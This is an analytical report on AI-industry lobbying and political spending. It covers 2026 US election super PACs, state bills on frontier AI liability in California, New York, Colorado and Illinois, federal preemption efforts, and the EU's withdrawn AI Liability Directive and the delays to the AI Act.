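A group's overall win rate is very weak evidence of its influence, because the group can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, so its overall win rate would also overstate its influence.

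The losses in close races are weak evidence too. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Democrats won a landslide, with perhaps 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Ricketts was the only Republican in the table to win. Knowing only each candidate's party would have been enough to predict almost every result. Public First and Guardrails Alliance look more successful than Leading the Future partly because they spent money against Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

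Primaries are a better test of whether the spending worked, because the candidates belong to the same party. The results were mixed. Gober won the nomination in Texas. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million on an attempted comeback by Jesse Jackson Jr., according to Common Dreams. But cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped Bean. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that the two industries mostly lost in the state. Estimating how many votes the ads gained would require something like polling before and after they ran, in similar races with and without them.

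Polls suggest that the industry's side avoided talking about AI because most Americans want it regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a 2026 poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and voters asked directly about an issue may overstate its effect on them. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most votes outside local races and ballot measures, although the new Congress is now much more likely to pass strong AI laws. If most voters favour AI rules but vote on other issues, a candidate who opposes the rules can still win as long as the campaign is about something else. The fight over Bores made it harder to keep campaigns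 on other subjects because it put AI in the news for months.

The warning to other candidates might have worked even where the ads did not. This is difficult to measure, because election results would not show whether a legislator had quietly dropped a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign. The visible evidence suggests that it did not work. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, openly attacked AI super PAC money and won a race for the state Senate in June. The threat also brought in money for the other side. Curi reports that AI safety groups and donors spent $48 million on the elections, and that donors said they gave mainly because they feared industry spending would silence candidates. By October, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

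## Company lobbying and AI bills in the United States

Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York, Colorado and Illinois debated AI bills that would have changed who pays for harm. Technology companies lobbied on these bills, and none of the resulting laws gives an injured person a new right to sue. Lobbying does not fully explain this outcome, because the companies often asked for opposite things, some of them lost, and governors, courts and the Trump administration had their own reasons for wanting changes.

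### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version legislators debated that summer covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to determine before release that their models posed no unreasonable risk of such harms, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer for careless safety work before anyone was hurt.

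Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta was especially worried that liability would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, because they can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with risks of this kind, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic offered its support if Wiener changed the bill. In a July 2024 letter, it proposed that the state stop judging safety plans in advance and instead hold developers responsible once harm occurred. The quality of a developer's plan would then count for or against it in court.

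Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amended bill dropped the perjury clause and a planned state agency for frontier models, and it let the attorney general seek penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The evidence of Anthropic's influence is unusually clear because its letter was public, similar changes followed within weeks, and Wiener said that they addressed the company's main concerns.

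The amended bill would still have given developers a duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, and barred them from using contracts to shift liability for breaching that duty onto customers. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by their cost and ignored how people used them, so a small but dangerous model would escape regulation. Taken at face value, this is an argument for regulating more companies, which the bill's opponents had not asked for. Newsom had also heard objections from Nancy Pelosi, other California Democrats in Congress, and academics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The veto alone doesn't show that company lobbying was decisive, though it may have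 been.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li for advice. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not impose a duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law partly matches this request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own reporting rules.

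### New York: the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban might also have helped private plaintiffs, since US courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

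Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and made most of the remaining duties similar to those in SB 53. New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links this to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

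That is plausible, and Leading the Future had already announced that it would spend money to defeat Alex Bores, the bill's co-author. But Hochul also had another reason to copy California, because two large states with the same rules would be harder to accuse of creating a patchwork of state laws. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before. Any of these could explain the weaker text, and they probably reinforced each other.

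### Colorado: the duty of care goes

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, the act gave both developers and deployers a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the act's detailed rules, which included yearly impact assessments for deployers, was presumed to have met this duty unless someone proved otherwise.

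The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, removed this duty of care. From January 2027, developers must tell deployers what a system is for and what its known limits are, and deployers must tell people when they use a system and explain decisions that go against those people. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

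The new law also contains a section on liability, which applies when someone sues for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws:

- Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and the law creates no new joint and several liability.
- The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, documented or contracted for.
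- A contract clause is void if it makes one company cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts.

The second rule clearly favours developers. If an employer buys software for scheduling shifts and uses it to choose whom to hire, the employer alone is liable for any discrimination. The third rule is more even-handed because it voids indemnities in both directions. It stops deployers from shifting liability to developers, which is how the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it, but it also stops a powerful developer from making a small employer pay for the developer's mistakes. The one exception helps developers, who may still demand an indemnity against uses they never intended if they supplied the required documents.

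The section doesn't affect other claims. SB 189 expressly preserves product liability law, and it wouldn't change the position of the warehouse firm with the corrupted database, because that case involved no decision about a job or a loan.

Industry pressure on Colorado's 2024 AI act included a lawsuit by xAI, which the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. According to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act on 27 April 2026. Four days later, legislators introduced SB 189, a bill to revise the act. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but the idea of revising the act was older. Governor Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and he then convened a working group to find a compromise.

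Some industry and advocacy groups took the same positions at the hearing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the Colorado Technology Association, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, hospitals and a disability coalition all spoke for the bill. The state Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several union representatives wanted amendments. No witness asked the committee to reject the bill. By then, the alternative was an act that the state could not enforce, so some consumer and civil rights groups may have been supporting the best bill they thought they could get.

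### Illinois: a shield for the largest disasters

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have taken claims away from victims of AI harms. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. Titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, it would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for a critical harm unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. Claims against such a developer for negligence, a defective product or strict liability would have failed.

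The shield applies when a model causes death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes only the first requirement, the size of the harm. The second requirement covers AI agents that act on their own. The warehouse firm could still have sued over its $100,000 loss. If the same model had broken into thousands of companies and caused more than $1 billion in damage, those companies might have had no claim against a developer that was only careless.

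The conditions would have been easy to meet. A protocol needed only "a high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. SB 3444 required no audit. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety rules under the EU's AI Act or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had asked California to accept the same two alternatives six months earlier. This suggests that OpenAI influenced the bill's text as well as endorsing it, although the drafter could have copied the idea from OpenAI's public letter.

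Other parts of the bill came from legislation that restricted developers. Its definition of critical harm, including the passage about crimes without human intervention, closely follows the one in the RAISE Act. Similar wording shows where drafters found their language, but it is weak evidence of whose interests they had in mind.

OpenAI said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company also presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. This claim had some basis, since the bill would have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework, and its provisions, including the liability shield, would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

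Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter in law when it does something highly dangerous, so SB 3444 set "the bar very low" by requiring proof of intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little.

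SB 3444 failed. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists several extended committee deadlines and no vote before the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. By the end of May, legislators had passed a different bill, SB 315, by a large majority. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, to have outside auditors check each year whether the developers follow them.

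OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed it, as did the Chamber of Progress. All three groups argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards yet. Illinois adopted the bill, including the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. But SB 315 does not address who compensates victims. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the frontier law. OpenAI went from backing immunity to backing audits in a few months, and accepted no new liability to victims in either case.

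### The case for one national rule

Companies that want Congress to override state AI laws usually argue first that the laws differ too much from state to state. A company that sells nationwide has to track AI bills in every state and obey those that pass. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* adds that the differences also hurt ordinary people, because a worker fired by an algorithm in Colorado has different legal options from one fired the same way in a state with no AI law.

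Companies' complaint about differing state AI laws is weaker for frontier developers than for deployers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a template that has in effect become a national standard. OpenAI calls this way of building a national standard "reverse federalism". Developers still have to deal with different agencies, audit rules and whistleblower provisions, which costs money. But the laws duplicate each other more than they conflict, and a developer can obey all three by following the strictest. Deployers may face separate state rules on hiring, insurance, health care and chatbots.

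Another argument against AI bills is that they burden small firms. Critics of Colorado's original act said that its compliance costs would fall hardest on these firms, which have fewer lawyers. The argument mostly doesn't apply to the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Liability can still threaten small firms, since anyone can be sued, and a judgment that Google could easily pay could bankrupt a startup. However, the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that some startups may prefer vague liability to detailed rules, because the rules cost money now and a lawsuit may never come.

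Companies also warn about competition with China. They argue that if American developers are liable for every use of their models, development will move to countries with fewer rules, and Americans will end up using AI that had less oversight. For liability, this is only partly right. A victim in Illinois can sue under Illinois law wherever the developer trained the model, so moving the laboratory abroad would not avoid the rule. But collecting money from a foreign developer is harder, and if the model is open-weight, there may be no American seller to sue either. A strict rule could therefore favour developers that American courts can't reach, unless deployers are liable too.

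A more basic objection from supporters of state laws is that a national rule can't improve on fifty state rules until Congress passes one. The fight in Congress has largely been about whether to remove state laws before agreeing on a replacement.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium exempted laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but Colorado's AI Act would not have. The Institute for Law & AI describes the plan as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued against it in the New York Times.

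Senators removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, but they were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who worried about child safety and musicians' rights. When Blackburn abandoned the deal, the moratorium was clearly going to fail, and Cruz voted to remove it too. State officials had also lobbied hard against it, and 40 attorneys general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis supported the moratorium, even though it would have blocked Colorado's own law.

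An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the order put indirect pressure on states. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue them, and told the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws and explain how it might withhold broadband money from the states that had them. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what AI models produce. By April 2026 neither the Commerce Department nor the Commission had published what the order required, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. But the Justice Department intervened in Colorado that month and helped to stop a state AI law.

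The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft from the same week, would have put a duty of care on chatbot developers.

The framework's position on misuse is easiest to defend when someone deliberately uses a general-purpose model to commit a crime. It fits the coat case badly because the customer didn't misuse anything and the retailer didn't do so on purpose. A developer could not easily blame a third party for the break-in. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that creators should be liable for what they build, so companies could not count on the administration to keep to the March framework.

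In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set federal transparency and incident-reporting rules for frontier models and override state laws on AI development for three years. States would keep control over how people use and deploy AI. The draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models and preempt a California law on disclosing training data, according to a document from Trahan's office (Roll Call, 2026).

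The line between development and deployment is hard to draw, and where it falls could decide a liability case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the distinction fails because the core safety work happens during development. If a state made developers liable when a poorly trained agent damages someone's database, a developer could argue that the law regulates training, while the victim could argue that it regulates use. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft bill. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing it as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

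In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has narrower preemption and requires independent assessments of frontier developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The revision came within weeks and mostly addressed criticism of the draft from outside the industry, so groups other than companies can also influence a bill's text.

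Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had opposed the 2025 moratorium and OpenAI's bill in Illinois, so its public record on preemption did not reliably indicate what it would propose in private.

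### Evidence that lobbying caused these outcomes

The table lists measures on which companies or their trade groups took a public position.

| Measure | For | Against | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, as amended | Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Veto |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Law |
| 2025 moratorium | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | Senate removed it |
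| Colorado SB 189 | Colorado Technology Association | Nobody at the Senate hearing, though some wanted changes | Law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI | Anthropic | No vote |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic | NetChoice and two other trade groups | Law |

Anthropic took a side on five of these measures and lost only on SB 1047, while the companies with the largest lobbying budgets lost several times. Anthropic may have picked positions that were already popular, so its record doesn't show that it has more influence. A list of final outcomes also leaves out the changes that companies obtained along the way and the bills that legislators were afraid to introduce.

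*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Political scientists therefore don't count all successful lobbying as capture. The industry must have intended the change and brought it about, and the change must have harmed the public. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 meet only part of this test. Anthropic meant to change the bill and very probably did. Whether the change harmed the public depends on how well the state would have judged safety plans, and supporters of AI regulation disagree about that. The Illinois shield comes closer to serving a private interest at the public's expense, but it didn't pass.

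In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss, while 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. If the experts are right, tracking bills from first text to outcome will miss much of companies' influence. But the study collected opinions about influence rather than measuring it, and experts who worry about regulatory capture may have been more willing to take part.

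Research on other industries suggests why the results look so mixed. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often, and that nothing changed on most issues. The lack of change favors those who are content with current law. The federal record on AI fits this pattern, since supporters of preemption and supporters of new liability have both failed to pass a bill.

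Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying spending on US energy policy changed a policy's chance of becoming law very little, yet returned more than 130% on average because the policies were worth so much. The same arithmetic could apply to AI. If a new duty of care would cost a developer $1 billion, then $5 million of lobbying pays for itself by making the law half a percentage point less likely. Nobody could detect an effect that small from six measures, so the failures don't prove that the money had no effect. The companies' spending can be rational even if most of their visible campaigns fail.

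The best-supported conclusion is that companies have influenced the details of bills more reliably than whether the bills pass. The evidence that they changed details is direct in California and suggestive in Illinois. Factors other than company lobbying could fully explain nearly all of the vetoes, votes and repeals.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced AI, on consumer protection and possibly on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Reuters did not identify a specific bill. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

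Trahan will be in the majority, but her October draft on strict liability is far from the White House's March position. The draft would probably need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump would have to sign it. The obvious request for Republicans and Trump to make in return is preemption, which would bring state tort law back into the negotiation.

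## Company lobbying and AI rules in the European Union

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a directive to help people win compensation for harm from AI systems. In February 2025, two weeks after 12 industry associations asked it to withdraw the proposal, the Commission announced that it would. In 2026 the EU also delayed many of the safety duties in the AI Act, its main law on AI. Companies had lobbied against both sets of rules, but some governments also had doubts about them, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered.

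### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make claims based on fault easier to prove, because victims usually can't see how an AI system works and may not be able to afford to find out. It would not have created new duties, and each member state would have kept its own definitions of fault and damage.

One of its two tools was court-ordered disclosure of evidence, which applied only to high-risk systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as hiring, education and credit. People who suspected that such a system had harmed them would first ask the developer or deployer for its records. If the company refused and the claim was plausible, a court could order it to hand them over. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant defied the order, the court would presume the breach of duty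 of care that the records were meant to prove.

The other tool was a presumption about causation. Victims normally have to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault led the AI system to produce the harmful output. Under the directive, a court would presume the link between fault and output if:

- the company had breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output
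- the victim had proved that the output led to the damage.

A failure to file documents with a regulator, for example, would not have been enough. The defendant could rebut either presumption with evidence.

### Example: a refused loan

A self-employed plumber applies for a bank loan. An AI system that the bank bought from a developer gives the plumber a low credit score, and the bank refuses the loan. The plumber borrows elsewhere and pays €6,000 more in interest. The plumber suspects that the developer trained the system on data that included very few self-employed people, and sues the developer.

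| What the plumber must establish | Without the directive | With the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer used poor data, in breach of a duty | Prove it, probably without access to the developer's records | Ask a court to order disclosure; if the developer defies the order, the court presumes the breach |
| The poor data caused the low score | Prove it, probably with a technical expert | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
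| The low score led to the refusal | Prove it | Prove it |
| The refusal cost €6,000, and national law compensates such losses | Prove it | Prove it |

Without the directive, the first two steps could easily cost more than the €6,000 at stake. Some countries already had similar tools in national law, so the directive's effect would have varied by country.

The directive's two tools could also have conflicted. In a high-risk case, a court was not to apply the presumption of causation if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. If disclosure gave the plumber very good records, the developer could argue that the plumber no longer needed the presumption.

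To sue the bank instead, the plumber would have had to show a different fault, such as that the bank ignored the developer's instructions or gave the system irrelevant data.

The directive would have been less useful to the warehouse firm whose database an AI shopping agent corrupted. A customer-service agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the firm could not have used the disclosure tool. It could have used the presumption only if the court thought the link would be excessively difficult to prove. If neither the retailer nor the AI company had been careless, the firm would have received nothing.

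### What businesses obtained before the proposal

The Commission held a public consultation before it drafted the directive and received 233 responses. Consumer groups, citizens and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. Many, especially smaller ones, accepted some easing of the burden of proof but warned against shifting it entirely to defendants.

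The Commission chose presumptions that defendants could rebut, and postponed the question of strict liability until a review five years after the directive took effect in national law. Businesses' influence on this choice is documented, because the Commission cited their negative feedback as one reason for rejecting stronger measures. But many business associations later opposed the proposal.

### How the Commission withdrew it

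A directive needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents national governments. Governments showed little interest in this one from the start, and both institutions suspended work on it until they had agreed the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent them an updated text that gave more responsibility to companies deploying AI, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

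On 29 January 2025, 12 industry associations, including CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and groups representing medical device and drug companies, published *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*. They argued that the EU should first test its revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability for defective products to software, and that another law would add cost and uncertainty.

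The argument for waiting was reasonable, but two others were weaker. The associations said that the directive would disrupt contracts that divide responsibility between businesses, but it covered only claims outside contract, such as a borrower's claim against a developer. They also cited an appraisal by the Parliament's research service as confirmation that nobody had shown a clear legal gap. As they described it, the appraisal found only that the Commission had not made clear how the directive would interact with other laws. In September 2024 the same service had published a study proposing a wider scope for the directive, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file.

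The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would consider whether to propose something else.

Axel Voss, the centre-right German who was steering the directive through Parliament, called the plan a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The law firm Wiggin also quotes him as saying that the Commission had chosen a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". But Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, describes a committee debate in which Voss said that Parliament would consider dropping the directive if it added no value for businesses, consumers or governments.

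In April, civil society groups objected in an *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). The signatories included Mozilla and the consumer organisation BEUC, according to Euronews (2025). They argued that most victims could not prove that a company's faulty behaviour had caused their harm, and that without EU rules a victim's chances would depend on the country. They pointed out that the directive would not have kept any product off the market. The groups also thought the directive was too weak and wanted a replacement that included liability without fault.

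Parliament was divided. In May its internal market committee rejected the AI liability directive as premature by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal that summer. In December 2025 the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

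The governments' reluctance could explain the directive's withdrawal without any lobbying, although the timing also fits pressure from industry or the United States. Industry associations got exactly what they had asked for within two weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the day the Commission adopted its work programme. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, connected Vance's attack to the withdrawal. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. Companies may have encouraged the governments' reluctance in national capitals, but no public document seems to show it.

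### What product liability does not reach

Since the withdrawal, fault-based claims have depended on each member state's tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. The revised Product Liability Directive will help some victims, but it doesn't cover every defendant or every kind of harm.

The directive leaves out people like the plumber. The civil society groups point out that it doesn't allow claims against a deployer, such as a bank, insurer or public body that uses another company's AI system. A claim against the developer would probably fail too, because the directive compensates harm such as injury and property damage, and the plumber lost only money. It also doesn't cover discrimination, or losses suffered by companies like the warehouse firm.

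The AI Act does not fill this gap. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, argues that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone (interview cited in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

### Lobbying on the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk uses. This left open how to treat general-purpose models, which can write a poem or rank job applicants. If the law treated the models themselves as high-risk, their developers would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Otherwise, most of these duties would fall on companies that built or used them for a high-risk purpose.

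OpenAI argued for the second approach. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023) made the paper public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of its main language model at the time, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

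The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk. It created a separate category with fewer duties for "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded and adds that OpenAI had encouraged the separate category. The paper proves what OpenAI wanted, but not that OpenAI changed the law, because two much larger companies wanted the same thing and the act already regulated AI mainly by its use.

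In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules for foundation models further by proposing codes of conduct in place of binding duties, with no penalties at first. Two European developers, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had also argued against strict rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The companies clearly had access, but the French and German governments also wanted successful AI companies of their own and might have taken the same position without lobbying. The three governments lost on the main point, since the final act has binding duties for general-purpose models, and the heaviest apply only to the most capable.

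### The delay for high-risk systems

The Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The table gives the main dates as of December 2026. The previous dates for high-risk systems come from *EU AI Omnibus*, an online summary, and the new ones from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

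| Rule | Earlier date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission can enforce duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Member states apply the revised Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
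| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also affects liability. A national court can treat the breach of a safety duty as evidence of fault, but the plumber can't rely on the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring until they apply. The delay would also have weakened the AI Liability Directive, had it survived, because the directive used the same requirements to define when the developer of a high-risk system was at fault.

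The EU's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and testing procedures were not ready, as Clyde & Co note. This was a real problem because companies were waiting for standards that would tell them how to comply. But industry also had far more access than its critics while the Commission was preparing the package. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German group LobbyControl and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counts 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at five Commission workshops. It also argues that the wider digital package closely matched the demands of large technology companies. This is stronger evidence of industry influence than a shared aim, but it doesn't show that the Commission would have kept the original dates if fewer companies had attended.

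Industry did not get everything it wanted. In March 2026, 45 associations asked for further changes, and Meta complained that the digital package "falls significantly short".

Companies also tried to influence the EU through Washington. In March 2025, CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the Trump administration to oppose foreign rules that could hold back American AI companies, according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*.

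### What companies spend in Brussels

The digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports these figures from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

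The groups' 2026 report gives a lower figure of €73 million because it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta spent more on US federal lobbying, at $26.3 million in 2025.

The comparison is rough, because the two systems differ in several ways:

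- Unlike US reporting, the EU's Transparency Register is voluntary. Lobbyists have incentives to join, but it can't fine anyone for false entries.
- EU entries are yearly, not quarterly, have no common deadline, and give only a range such as €500,000 to €599,999. LobbyControl uses the bottom of each range.
- The EU definition of lobbying is wider and includes indirect work, some of which US companies don't have to report.

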